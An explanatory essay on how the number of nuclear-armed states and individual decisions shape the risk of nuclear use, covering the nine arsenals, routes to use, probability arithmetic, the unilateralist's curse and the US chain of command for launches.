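# How the Number of Nuclear-Armed Actors and a Single Bad Decision Set the Risk of Nuclear Use

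## Nine arsenals and the ways a nuclear weapon could come to be used

Nuclear weapons get their explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one of them can destroy the centre of a city. In August 1945, the United States dropped one on Hiroshima and one on Nagasaki, in Japan, killing between 150,000 and 246,000 people. No country has used one in war since, but nine now have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. People who worry about this often say that "it only takes one", because a single bad decision could be enough for a weapon to explode, even if most of these governments are careful.

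A single bad decision can mean a decision by one of the nine nuclear-armed states. In that case, the caution of eight governments does not make up for recklessness in the ninth, and a tenth nuclear-armed state would add another chance of a bad decision. It can also mean a decision by one person inside a state, such as a president, a general or a submarine captain. Then the number of governments matters less than how many people are able to launch and whether anyone can stop them. That depends on command arrangements, which differ from state to state.

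*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) helps connect the two readings. In its model, a state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises with threats and tension, and a threshold, the level of inclination at which it would act. Individuals also have inclinations and thresholds, but only those of people with both the authority and the capacity to launch matter. If one leader has both, that leader's threshold is in effect the state's. If two people must agree, the state's threshold is in effect that of the more reluctant person.

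Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judges that the risk from individual leaders' decisions has become more pressing. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), he pointed to a drift towards authoritarian rule in some nuclear-armed states. He said observers can no longer assume that leaders there will get accurate data in a nuclear crisis or act rationally under tension.

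### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that the nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. A warhead is the part of a missile or bomb that explodes. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading them on to launchers. Retired warheads are waiting to be dismantled.

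| State | First test | Deployed | Stored | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 2,604 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 1,930 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 586 | – | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 10 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 105 | – | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 178 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | – | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | none confirmed | – | 90 | – | 90 |
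| North Korea | 2006 | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| All nine | | 4,012 | 5,733 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads has fallen far from its peak of about 70,300 in 1986, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*. It is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use grew by about 130 during 2025, the ninth yearly rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). About ninety of the extra warheads are Russian, but Kristensen and Korda attribute most of the Russian increase to a revised estimate rather than to real growth.

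None of these figures is an official count, and some are little better than informed guesses. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. It has made enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 90, partly because of the number of aircraft and missiles that could carry them. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads and has probably assembled about 60. The figures from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, the two that journalists quote most, agree almost exactly, but largely the same people produce both, so the agreement does not confirm either.

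An arsenal's readiness may matter more than its size to the chance of a weapon being used. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles that crews can fire at short notice. Nearly all are American or Russian, and the rest are British or French. Pakistan is thought to store its warheads separately from its missiles. A government that does this cannot respond to a warning with a nuclear launch within minutes, so its officers have more time to find out if the warning is false. China and India are thought to have stored their warheads this way in the past. Kristensen and Korda think both may now deploy a few warheads in peacetime, though with considerable uncertainty. China is also building an early-warning system that could let it launch before incoming missiles land.

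Most pairs of the nine have no quarrel that could plausibly end in nuclear use. The rival pairs are the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Britain and France, as members of NATO, with Russia; and India with Pakistan and China. Israel's main enemy, Iran, has no nuclear weapons, although Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, guesses that recent wars have made Iran more likely to have them within ten years.

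No treaty has limited the two largest arsenals since the last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the long-range warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, as The Jerusalem Post reported, along with the missiles and bombers that carry them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* that the two states were without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

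Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement. Donald Trump turned the offer down, and his Secretary of State called for arms control that includes China. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations had begun by December. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, 2026). They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kimball was unimpressed because the same three states, with Britain and France, had made the same declaration in 2022, and the five have had a forum for such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

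When the treaty expired, the two states lost its caps and an agreed way of learning about each other's forces. They had stopped exchanging public data on deployed warheads in 2023, and the expiry removed the obligation to resume. This does not directly cause a launch, but planners who know less about an opponent can more easily assume the worst.

### Five routes to use

Nuclear use means the explosion of at least one nuclear weapon against an opponent, whoever ordered it. Nuclear war means a nuclear attack by one state on another. A nuclear bomb set off by terrorists would therefore count as nuclear use but not nuclear war, unless a government responded with a nuclear attack on another state.

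Most simply, a leader could deliberately order a nuclear attack, knowing that no one else has launched one. The only example is the American bombing of Japan in 1945, when no other state had nuclear weapons, so the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Since then, fear of retaliation, which strategists call deterrence, has made a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine. Bunn can still think of situations in which a leader might expect to gain from starting one. The victim might have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. The opponent's forces might look so vulnerable that a first strike could destroy most of them. Or a leader losing a conventional war might fire one or two nuclear weapons to avoid defeat, betting that the other side would not dare a devastating reply. In any of these situations, a leader could reason coherently from a bad estimate of the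 opponent's response and still make a disastrous decision.

In a mistaken launch, the leader also gives an order, but in the false belief that an attack is already under way. In 1995, Russian radar picked up a scientific rocket from Norway that looked like an incoming nuclear missile. Russia did not fire, so the incident is a close call, meaning an event that might have led to a nuclear explosion or a nuclear war but did not. Baum and colleagues write that Russia nearly launched, though they note that specialists disagree about such cases. Some think several came very close to war, while others think none has since 1945. Deterrence is a weak protection against a mistaken launch because a country that is afraid to strike first may still do so if it believes it is retaliating.

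An accidental detonation requires no decision. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground without producing a nuclear explosion. If either had, it would have killed Americans and would not have counted as use against an opponent. An accident leads to use if a weapon detonates on an opponent's territory, or if someone mistakes the blast for an attack and retaliates. Bunn, drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that a crisis makes both such accidents and escalation after them more likely.

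Unauthorised use is use by people who hold the weapons but lack permission from the lawful authority. The nearest example is from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American forces dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the commanding officer, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo without an order from Moscow to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In other accounts Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine was never close to firing. If the first version is right, Savitsky could not have started a nuclear war alone, because he needed another officer's agreement to launch.

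The last route is escalation from a conventional conflict. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought briefly with aircraft, missiles and drones, and India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably also have nuclear roles. SIPRI reported that both governments took steps to keep the fighting from growing. A commander whose base is under attack may be unable to tell whether the enemy is targeting his ordinary aircraft or his country's nuclear weapons, and the attacker may not realize that the strike has created this doubt. Escalation is called inadvertent when one side deliberately takes a military action without knowing that it crosses the opponent's threshold.

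These routes overlap. Escalation leads to nuclear use only if someone gives an order, lawful or not, and a false warning is most convincing during a war. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States confronted the Soviet submarine B-59, considered invading Cuba while Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and for a time mistook a satellite for a missile heading towards Florida. Adding up separate risk estimates for each route may therefore count some paths to war twice.

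### One weapon and a large war

In limited use, one or a few nuclear weapons explode, and the fighting then stops or stays small. In a full-scale war, the two sides fire hundreds or thousands at each other's forces and cities. One decision can cause the first explosion, but a full-scale war usually takes at least one more, by the side that was hit. "It only takes one" is therefore truer of limited use than of full-scale war. The most likely exception is a mistaken launch, because a leader who wrongly believes a large attack is on its way may respond with a large one.

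Nobody knows how often limited use would grow into full-scale war, because there is no history to go by. In a 2008 model of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, described by Baum and colleagues, the engineer Martin Hellman simply tried probabilities from 10 to 50 percent.

Even if the fighting did stop, a single weapon on a city could kill on the scale of Hiroshima. A regional war might also do harm far outside the region. Bunn cites modelling in which a war between India and Pakistan causes a "nuclear fall", a milder form of the global cooling known as nuclear winter. One explosion would also end the record of non-use since 1945. A state's threshold for using nuclear weapons depends partly on the strength of the international norm against it, so the next leader to consider using one might find the decision easier.

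### Annual probability, conditional probability and independence

A commuter sets two alarm clocks on each of 250 working mornings a year. Each clock fails on one morning in 100, and she oversleeps only if both fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one clock failing does not change the chance that the other fails, both fail on one morning in 10,000. Her annual probability of oversleeping at least once is then about 2.5 percent.

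Now suppose that both clocks are plugged into the same socket and that only power cuts ever stop them. Each still fails one morning in a hundred, but they always fail together, so her annual probability of oversleeping rises to about 92 percent. The power cut is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several safeguards fail at once. The chance that the second clock fails, given that the first has failed, rises from 1 percent to 100 percent. The chance of one event given that another has happened is called a conditional probability.

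Small annual probabilities also add up over the years. In an illustration by Baum and colleagues, if wars break out at a steady rate of one per century, the chance of war is 1 percent in any given year, about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century. At a tenth of that rate, the chance over a century is still nearly 10 percent.

The weak point of such sums is the assumption that the risk is steady. Baum and colleagues argue that in a crisis, fighting is more likely to break out and more likely to end in a deliberate first strike, while certain kinds of false alarm become more frequent and officers become more willing to believe them. Because a crisis raises all these risks at once, an annual figure averaged over calm decades is a poor guide to a fortnight like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

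## How risk adds up across several nuclear-armed states

It takes only one state to use a nuclear weapon, so each additional nuclear-armed state adds another chance of nuclear use, unless its arrival makes the others less likely to use theirs. A second alarm clock has the opposite effect on a commuter's risk of oversleeping, because she oversleeps only if both clocks fail.

### Equal risks

Suppose that each state has the same annual probability, p, of using a nuclear weapon, and that the states are independent. A given state then gets through the year without using one with probability 1 − p. To find the chance that all n states do so, multiply n copies of 1 − p together. In every other case at least one state has used a weapon, so the chance of nuclear use in a year is:

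1 − (1 − p)^n

If p stays the same from year to year, and the years are also independent, the chance of nuclear use at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

The table gives the results when p is 0.1 percent, or one chance in a thousand per state per year. This round figure is for illustration and is not an estimate.

| Nuclear-armed states | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
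| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 36% | 59% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |

If each of nine states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using nuclear weapons each year, the chance of nuclear use within 50 years would be more than one in three. At a given yearly chance per state, the total risk depends only on the number of states multiplied by the number of years. Nine states over 50 years make 450 state-years, the same total as two states over 225 years.

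For a single year, adding the risks is accurate enough. Nine times 0.1 percent is 0.9 percent, and the formula gives 0.896 percent. Over 50 years, addition gives 45 percent instead of 36 percent, because it counts a future with several nuclear uses once for each use.

The same arithmetic underlies a remark in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post about a debate between the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan. Waltz argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons was better than the alternatives, and Sagan argued that it made a disaster more likely. The blogger called this an unfair fight, because Sagan "has to be right just once" and Waltz has to be right every time. Given enough time, any constant annual risk above zero does make nuclear use almost certain, but how long that takes depends on the size of the risk, which the remark doesn't help us estimate. At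 0.1 percent per state per year, nine states reach an even chance of nuclear use after 77 years, and at one in a million they take about 77,000 years.

Knopf (2002) argues in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* that a theory may predict correctly more often than its rivals and still be a poor basis for policy if its few failures are nuclear wars.

### Unequal risks

Nothing suggests that the nine states are equally likely to use nuclear weapons. If their annual probabilities are p1, p2 and so on up to pn, the chance of at least one use in a year is:

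1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

Suppose one state has a 1 percent annual probability of nuclear use and the other eight have 0.01 percent each. The total is then about 1.08 percent, and the one dangerous state accounts for nearly all of it. If one of the eight gave up its weapons, the total would fall only to 1.07 percent. Halving the dangerous state's risk would lower the total to 0.58 percent. The average across all nine is 0.12 percent, which is about an eighth of the dangerous state's risk and twelve times the risk of each of the others.

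In a world like this, the danger depends much more on which state has the high risk than on how many states have nuclear weapons, and the high-risk state can change. In the model by Baum and colleagues, a hawkish president will tend to have a lower threshold for nuclear use than a dovish one. A dovish president may still run the higher risk if a foreign government acts very aggressively during that presidency.

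The number of states matters again if observers cannot tell where the next dangerous government will appear. If every state is equally likely to get a reckless leader, and such a leader is equally dangerous anywhere, adding a tenth state to nine raises the expected risk by about a ninth. The unequal example is therefore a good reason to watch particular governments closely, but it offers little reassurance about new nuclear-armed states.

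### Crises that several states share

In the alarm-clock example, a common cause made oversleeping a hundred times more likely because both clocks had to fail. When one failure is enough, a common cause makes the outcome less likely. If nine states each had an annual risk of 0.1 percent but only ever used nuclear weapons in the same years, the chance of nuclear use in a year would be 0.1 percent rather than 0.9 percent. However the risks are connected, the total lies between the largest single risk and the sum of all of them, and it is very close to the sum when the risks are independent.

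Shared crises do not make the formula underestimate the risk, provided that p, each state's annual probability of nuclear use, is a true average over calm and tense years. But p is easy to get wrong. Suppose that one year in 20 brings a crisis involving all nine states, and that each state's annual probability is 1.05 percent in a crisis year and 0.05 percent in any other. The average is still 0.1 percent. The chance of nuclear use is about 0.45 percent in a calm year and 9.1 percent in a crisis year, for an average of 0.88 percent, close to the 0.9 percent for independent states. About half of the risk falls in the crisis years, so an analyst who estimated p from calm years alone would miss about half of it.

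The twentyfold jump in this example is an invention, but large jumps are plausible because a crisis acts on several things at once. Baum and colleagues write the total yearly rate of nuclear war as a sum of two products:

λT × PT + λF × PF

λT is the yearly rate of threatening events, such as wars and confrontations, and PT is the chance that such an event leads a state to strike first on purpose. λF is the yearly rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack has begun, and PF is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch. If a crisis doubles all four values, both products quadruple, and so does the total.

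Few real crises would involve all nine states. The fighting of May 2025 presumably raised the risk for India and Pakistan far more than for Britain or North Korea. A fuller calculation would give each crisis its own list of participants.

Retaliation is the most obvious way in which one state's nuclear use depends on another's. It does not change the chance of at least one use, because the first weapon has already exploded by then, but it greatly increases the number of deaths. A low chance of first use therefore does not imply a low expected number of deaths.

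Uncertainty about p also makes outcomes in different years correlated. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 0.19 percent. The average is again 0.1 percent, and the chance of nuclear use in the first year is still about 0.9 percent. Over 50 years, however, the chance is about 31 percent instead of 36. It is about 4 percent if p is low and about 57 percent if p is high. Fifty years without nuclear use would be some evidence for the low value, raising its probability from one half to about 69 percent, but would still leave the high value with a probability of about 31 percent.

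### Rival pairs

Most routes to nuclear use start with a quarrel between two states, so it makes sense to count pairs of states as well as individual states. Each of n states can pair with n − 1 others, but multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Nine states form 36 pairs and ten form 45, so a tenth state would increase the number of states by 11 percent and the number of pairs by 25 percent.

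The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states, but the risk from quarrels depends on how many of those pairs are dangerous. Only seven of the 36 current pairs, those listed earlier, have a quarrel that could plausibly end in nuclear use. A tenth state would add nine pairs, but only as many dangerous ones as it had nuclear-armed enemies. A nuclear-armed Iran would probably add two dangerous pairs, with Israel and the United States, while a state on good terms with all nine would add none.

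States and pairs can go into one sum. Let a_i be the yearly rate at which state i uses nuclear weapons for reasons that do not involve another nuclear-armed state, for example in an attack on a country that has none. Let b_ij be the yearly rate of nuclear use arising from the quarrel between states i and j. Mistaken launches mostly belong here, because a warning of nuclear attack is believable only if somebody has the weapons and a motive to attack. The total yearly rate is:

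R = (sum of a_i over all states) + (sum of b_ij over all pairs)

A yearly rate differs from a yearly probability because an event could happen more than once in a year. Baum and colleagues convert a constant yearly rate R into the chance of at least one event in T years with the formula 1 − exp(−RT), where exp is the exponential function. When the rate is small, the rate and the probability are nearly equal. Even a rate of 0.1 per year gives a 9.5 percent chance in a year.

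Invented numbers can again illustrate how much the pairs matter. If every a_i is 0.02 percent a year, each of the seven rival pairs is 0.1 percent, and all other pairs are zero, the state terms add up to 0.18 percent and the pair terms to 0.7 percent, for a total of 0.88 percent. A tenth state without nuclear-armed enemies raises the total to 0.90 percent. A tenth state with two such enemies raises it to 1.10 percent, an increase of a quarter. In this example, the newcomer's two rivalries add ten times as much risk as its own state term.

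The pair terms can also share a common cause. Three of the seven rival pairs set a NATO member against Russia, and a war between NATO and Russia would endanger all three at once. Including the full estimated risk of such a war in each pair counts it three times. Treating NATO and Russia as a single pair reduces the number of rival pairs from seven to five.

### How much more careful would the others have to be?

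These calculations all hold the risk from each of the existing nine nuclear-armed states constant when a tenth state acquires nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about whether a newcomer makes the others more cautious, but arithmetic can show how much more cautious they would need to be to offset the risk it adds.

If each of n states has the same yearly risk p, the total yearly risk is roughly n × p. When a tenth state joins nine others, the total stays almost unchanged only if each state's p falls by a tenth, from 0.1 percent to 0.09 percent in the running example. If p falls by only 5 percent, the total rises from 0.9 to 0.95 percent, and if p falls by 20 percent, the total drops to 0.8 percent. In general, when one state joins n others, each p must fall by 1/(n + 1) to keep the total about the same, so each p would have had to fall by a third when the third state acquired nuclear weapons.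 The required fall shrinks as n grows because each new state adds a smaller share of the total.

When states carry unequal risks, the total stays level only if the existing states together reduce their risk by as much as the newcomer adds, which may be impossible. If a state with a risk of 1 percent joins nine states with 0.1 percent each, the total rises even if all nine reduce their risk to zero. If a state with a risk of 0.1 percent instead joins one state at 1 percent and eight at 0.01 percent, the eight safer states can reduce the total by at most 0.08 percentage points. The total can then stay level only if the most dangerous state becomes more careful, and that state may be the least likely to change its behavior in response to a newcomer.

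The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996) that predicting whether more nuclear-armed states make deliberate nuclear war more or less likely requires knowing how much the probability changes for each state, not just whether it rises or falls. Most models in economics and political science cannot provide that amount, so Brito and Intriligator advised caution about the whole formal debate. This is a fair objection to both sides, because newcomers can make everyone more careful and still make the world more dangerous. If each state becomes only 5 percent more careful, for example, the risk a newcomer adds can outweigh the reduction. Knopf likewise argues that nuclear weapons have stabilising and destabilising effects at the same time.

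Brito and Intriligator also thought that proliferation would probably affect the chance of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent behaviour. If they are right, caution can reduce less of the risk. Suppose that each state's 0.1 percent risk consists of 0.08 percent from accidents and mistakes and 0.02 percent from deliberate attack. To offset the risk from a tenth state of the same kind, fear of the newcomer would have to halve the risk of deliberate attack in every existing state. If the deliberate part were below 0.01 percent, even eliminating it would not be enough. This assumes that a newcomer doesn't change the risk of accidents in other states. A more careful government might lower that risk by looking after its weapons better, or raise it by putting more of them on alert.

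The same two economists had been more optimistic fifteen years earlier, in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981). *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Marisa, 1984), a master's paper written in The Hague, summarises this article and an earlier one from 1978. According to Marisa, they gave two reasons why each new nuclear-armed state restrains the rest. First, an attacker cannot be sure how the newcomer would react to a nuclear war. Second, a state that has just fought a nuclear war is weaker than the nuclear-armed states that stayed out, so the more of these there are, the worse its position afterwards.

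They expected proliferation to make pre-emptive strikes more likely at first. As the number of nuclear-armed states grew further, the chance of a calculated nuclear attack would fall until it was practically insignificant, but the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or mechanical failure would remain. They therefore wanted the superpowers to worry less about preventing all proliferation and more about preventing accidental war, perhaps partly by giving new nuclear-armed states better safeguards and command systems.

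The weak point, which they identified themselves in 1996, is that the total falls only if each state's p shrinks faster than the number of states grows. If p falls in proportion to 1/n, the total stays the same, and if it falls in proportion to 1/n², doubling the number of states halves the total. An attacker's fear of bystanders is a reason to expect p to fall somewhat, but we can't infer from it whether the fall is closer to 1/n or 1/n².

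Marisa also describes a similar 1982 result by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker, who concluded that the chance of a regional nuclear conflict rises for a time and then drops to zero once every country has nuclear weapons. They assumed that conflict is more likely between a nuclear-armed state and an unarmed one than between two nuclear-armed states.

Counting pairs of countries shows how such a curve can arise. If n countries in a region of ten have nuclear weapons, there are n(10 − n) pairs in which only one side has them. That makes nine pairs when one country is armed, 25 when five are, and none when all ten are. If nuclear use can happen only in these mixed pairs, the risk must rise and then vanish. But this assumes that two nuclear-armed states never attack each other with nuclear weapons, which is the point in dispute. Even if they never do, the number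 of mixed pairs in the world would keep rising until about 96 of the 193 members of the United Nations had nuclear weapons, and only nine have them now.

### The unilateralist's curse

These formulas don't explain why a state would make a disastrous decision. One possible reason is an honest mistake about whether an action would do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which every member wants only the common good and any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. They showed that such a group takes harmful actions too often, which they named the unilateralist's curse, and that the problem gets worse as the group grows.

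Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, The Progressive, worked out the mechanism and published it. Their decision alone was enough to end the secrecy that all four governments had kept. They believed that nuclear secrecy excluded the public from decisions about nuclear weapons, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb.

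In their model, the action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does harm. None of the N agents knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If V is −1, an agent acts wrongly only if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 15.9 percent. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is therefore:

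1 − (1 − 0.159)^N

The formula for several states applies again, with p now the chance that a single agent misjudges. The chance of at least one misjudgement is 16 percent with one agent, 29 percent with two, about 50 percent with four and 79 percent with nine.

Each of these agents is as likely to rate the action too low as too high, so none is reckless or biased. But an agent that rates a harmful action too low refrains, as it should, so only overestimates have any effect. If the agents averaged their estimates, the errors would tend to cancel, and the average would become more reliable as the group grew. When any agent can act alone, however, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less reliable as the group grows.

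The chance of a wrong act depends heavily on how bad the action is compared with the size of the agents' errors. At a true value of −3, the chance that at least one of nine agents acts wrongly is 1.2 percent. If the errors double in size, it rises to 46 percent. A nuclear attack is about as bad as an action can be, so it should be very hard to misjudge, but a frightened leader with a few minutes and poor information may make very large errors.

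Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Agents can share what they know before anyone acts. They can also refuse to act on a barely positive estimate, because an agent's choice to act changes the outcome only when everyone else has declined, and their refusal is evidence that the action is a bad idea. If V comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Or the agents can leave the decision to a law, a majority vote or even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member decide. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas also suggested building institutions that prevent such situations.

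The curse can also apply in reverse, when any single member can block something useful. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it, one overly pessimistic government can stop it. Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear-armed, can veto a resolution. Requiring two officers to agree to a launch uses the same structure for safety, because one person's misjudgement is then not enough to cause a launch.

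### Where nuclear decisions fit the model

Each of the nine nuclear-armed governments can use a nuclear weapon even if the other eight object, and the consequences would affect all of them. Nuclear use is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse in this respect, though not in others.

Leaders mostly pursue national aims, not the common good. A leader losing a conventional war may judge correctly that a nuclear strike would help his government, even though it would be terrible for the world. His decision does not rest on the kind of error in the model, so sharing information with other governments would not correct it. The model also requires the action to have the same value whoever takes it, but a nuclear attack has a different value for the attacker and the victim.

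Unlike the agents in the model, leaders also expect retaliation. Most nuclear attacks therefore look disastrous even from a selfish point of view, so a deliberate attack would usually take a far larger misjudgement than the 16 percent example suggests.

The nine leaders also do not consider the same action at the same time. In a crisis between India and Pakistan, the other seven are not deciding whether to attack. N is usually one or two for any one decision, and the larger number matters only because separate crises accumulate over the years. Putting nine into the formula and concluding that nuclear use has a 79 percent chance of happening would therefore be a mistake. The assumption that leaders make errors independently is also doubtful, since allies that share intelligence can all believe the same false report.

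The model fits the spread of nuclear weapons better than it fits their use. Several governments could pass on a weapon design, and each may sincerely think that arming a particular friend would make the world more stable. Only one of them has to act for the design to spread. Even in this case, money and alliances are likely to matter at least as much as honest error.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument but doubted how often it matters in practice. He pointed out that societies already have institutions that restrain lone actors, often built for other purposes. For example, many cities could afford to put sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere, which could cool the planet, but it seems very unlikely that one city would do so against the wishes of the rest of the world. Governments normally handle such matters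 in long negotiations, during which they also learn how the others judge the benefits and drawbacks.

Armstrong thought the curse deserves most attention in areas with little regulation, in new technologies, and where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Nuclear war clearly fits the last case, although nuclear weapons are not new and the states that have them regulate them internally. He argued that such risks are hard to manage because societies prepare badly for rare events, and because people with so little data rely on theories that lead them to very different conclusions. When estimates vary that widely, the highest one in a group is very unreliable. Governments have improved their safeguards after accidents and close calls, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war, so governments have had no chance to learn from one.

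## Who can launch: the checks inside each state

The calculations so far treated each government as a single decision-maker, but the risk of nuclear use also depends on each government's chain of command. The United States has published more about its chain of command than most nuclear-armed states have, so the American one is the easiest to follow.

### From the president to the missile

The American president has sole authority to order nuclear use and needs no one else's consent. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the president. The Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with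 the president's sole authority.

An order in response to an attack would begin with a warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch almost at once, and ground radars can pick up a long-range missile about ten minutes into its flight. Officers at the warning centres judge how likely the attack is to be real and call in increasingly senior people until someone connects the president to an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could advise the president, but any of these people might be out of reach, and the president can ignore them all.

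A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president can choose one of them, do nothing, or ask for something new. A new option takes longer because planners have to build it and lawyers have to review it, which they have already done for the options in the book. A president therefore needs less cooperation for a huge strike that the military planned years ago than for a small one that isn't in the book.

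Presidents prove their identity with a code on a card known as the biscuit. The card does not unlock any weapons. Once the Pentagon's command centre has confirmed who is speaking, it turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the launch crews. This can take as little as a minute. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from being armed until higher command supplies the code.

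Until this point, one person's decision is enough. The crews, however, work under a two-person rule, so no one handles or launches a nuclear weapon alone. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain, and about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles belong to squadrons of 50, each with five crews of two officers. A crew's two officers turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles, which can leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives and cannot be recalled.

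The voting rule stops any one crew from launching on its own, but it also allows a launch to go ahead when three of the five crews, six officers in all, refuse. Even if each crew decided independently and was as likely to refuse as to obey, at least two would vote to launch 81 percent of the time.

The whole chain depends on a network of, by some estimates, 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Its designers built it for speed. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, so by some estimates the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

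### What the crews can and cannot check

Launch crews check that an order is genuine, but they have almost no way to check that it is lawful, let alone wise, because an officer in an underground bunker does not know why the president gave it. Officers also learn to presume that orders from the proper authority are legal, and disobeying a legal order in wartime can bring the death penalty.

The people who hear from the president directly, at the command centre and Strategic Command, are best placed to object. They must refuse an illegal order, such as one for a strike that is unnecessary or disproportionate under the laws of war. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to ask for a nuclear strike, he would first want to know what was happening and why they were discussing nuclear weapons. He accepted that officers could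 in theory go along with an illegal order, but he could not imagine them doing so. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Kehler's assurance is most convincing outside a crisis, when officers aren't rushed. In a crisis, after a warning of attack, a nuclear order would seem far less strange, and officers would have little time to question it. They may also have no grounds to refuse an order that is legal but disastrous. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

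### One person's decision or several people's consent

Suppose that a country has 100 commanders, each able to launch alone, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so wrongly. Any one of them is enough, so the formula for several states applies again:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 = 0.995 percent

The risks almost add up, to about 1 percent a year. That is ten times the 0.1 percent assumed earlier for a whole state.

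Now suppose each commander needs the consent of a second officer, who would wrongly give it in one case in 10,000. If the two officers judge independently, their probabilities multiply, and the risk from each pair falls to 1 in 100 million a year. For all 100 pairs, it is about 1 in a million. In general, for m groups of k people who must all agree, the yearly risk is about m × q^k, where q is each person's chance of getting it wrong.

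The weak point is the assumption that the officers decide independently. Two officers who share training and information, and one of whom may command the other, are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose that 1 percent of bad decisions have a common cause that misleads both officers, such as a false report that war has begun, and that the second officer then always agrees. The yearly risk becomes 100 × 1/10,000 × 1/100, or about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than with independent officers. A third officer who believed the same report would not lower this risk, although a calculation that assumed full independence would put it at one in 10 billion. Very small figures for such systems therefore deserve suspicion.

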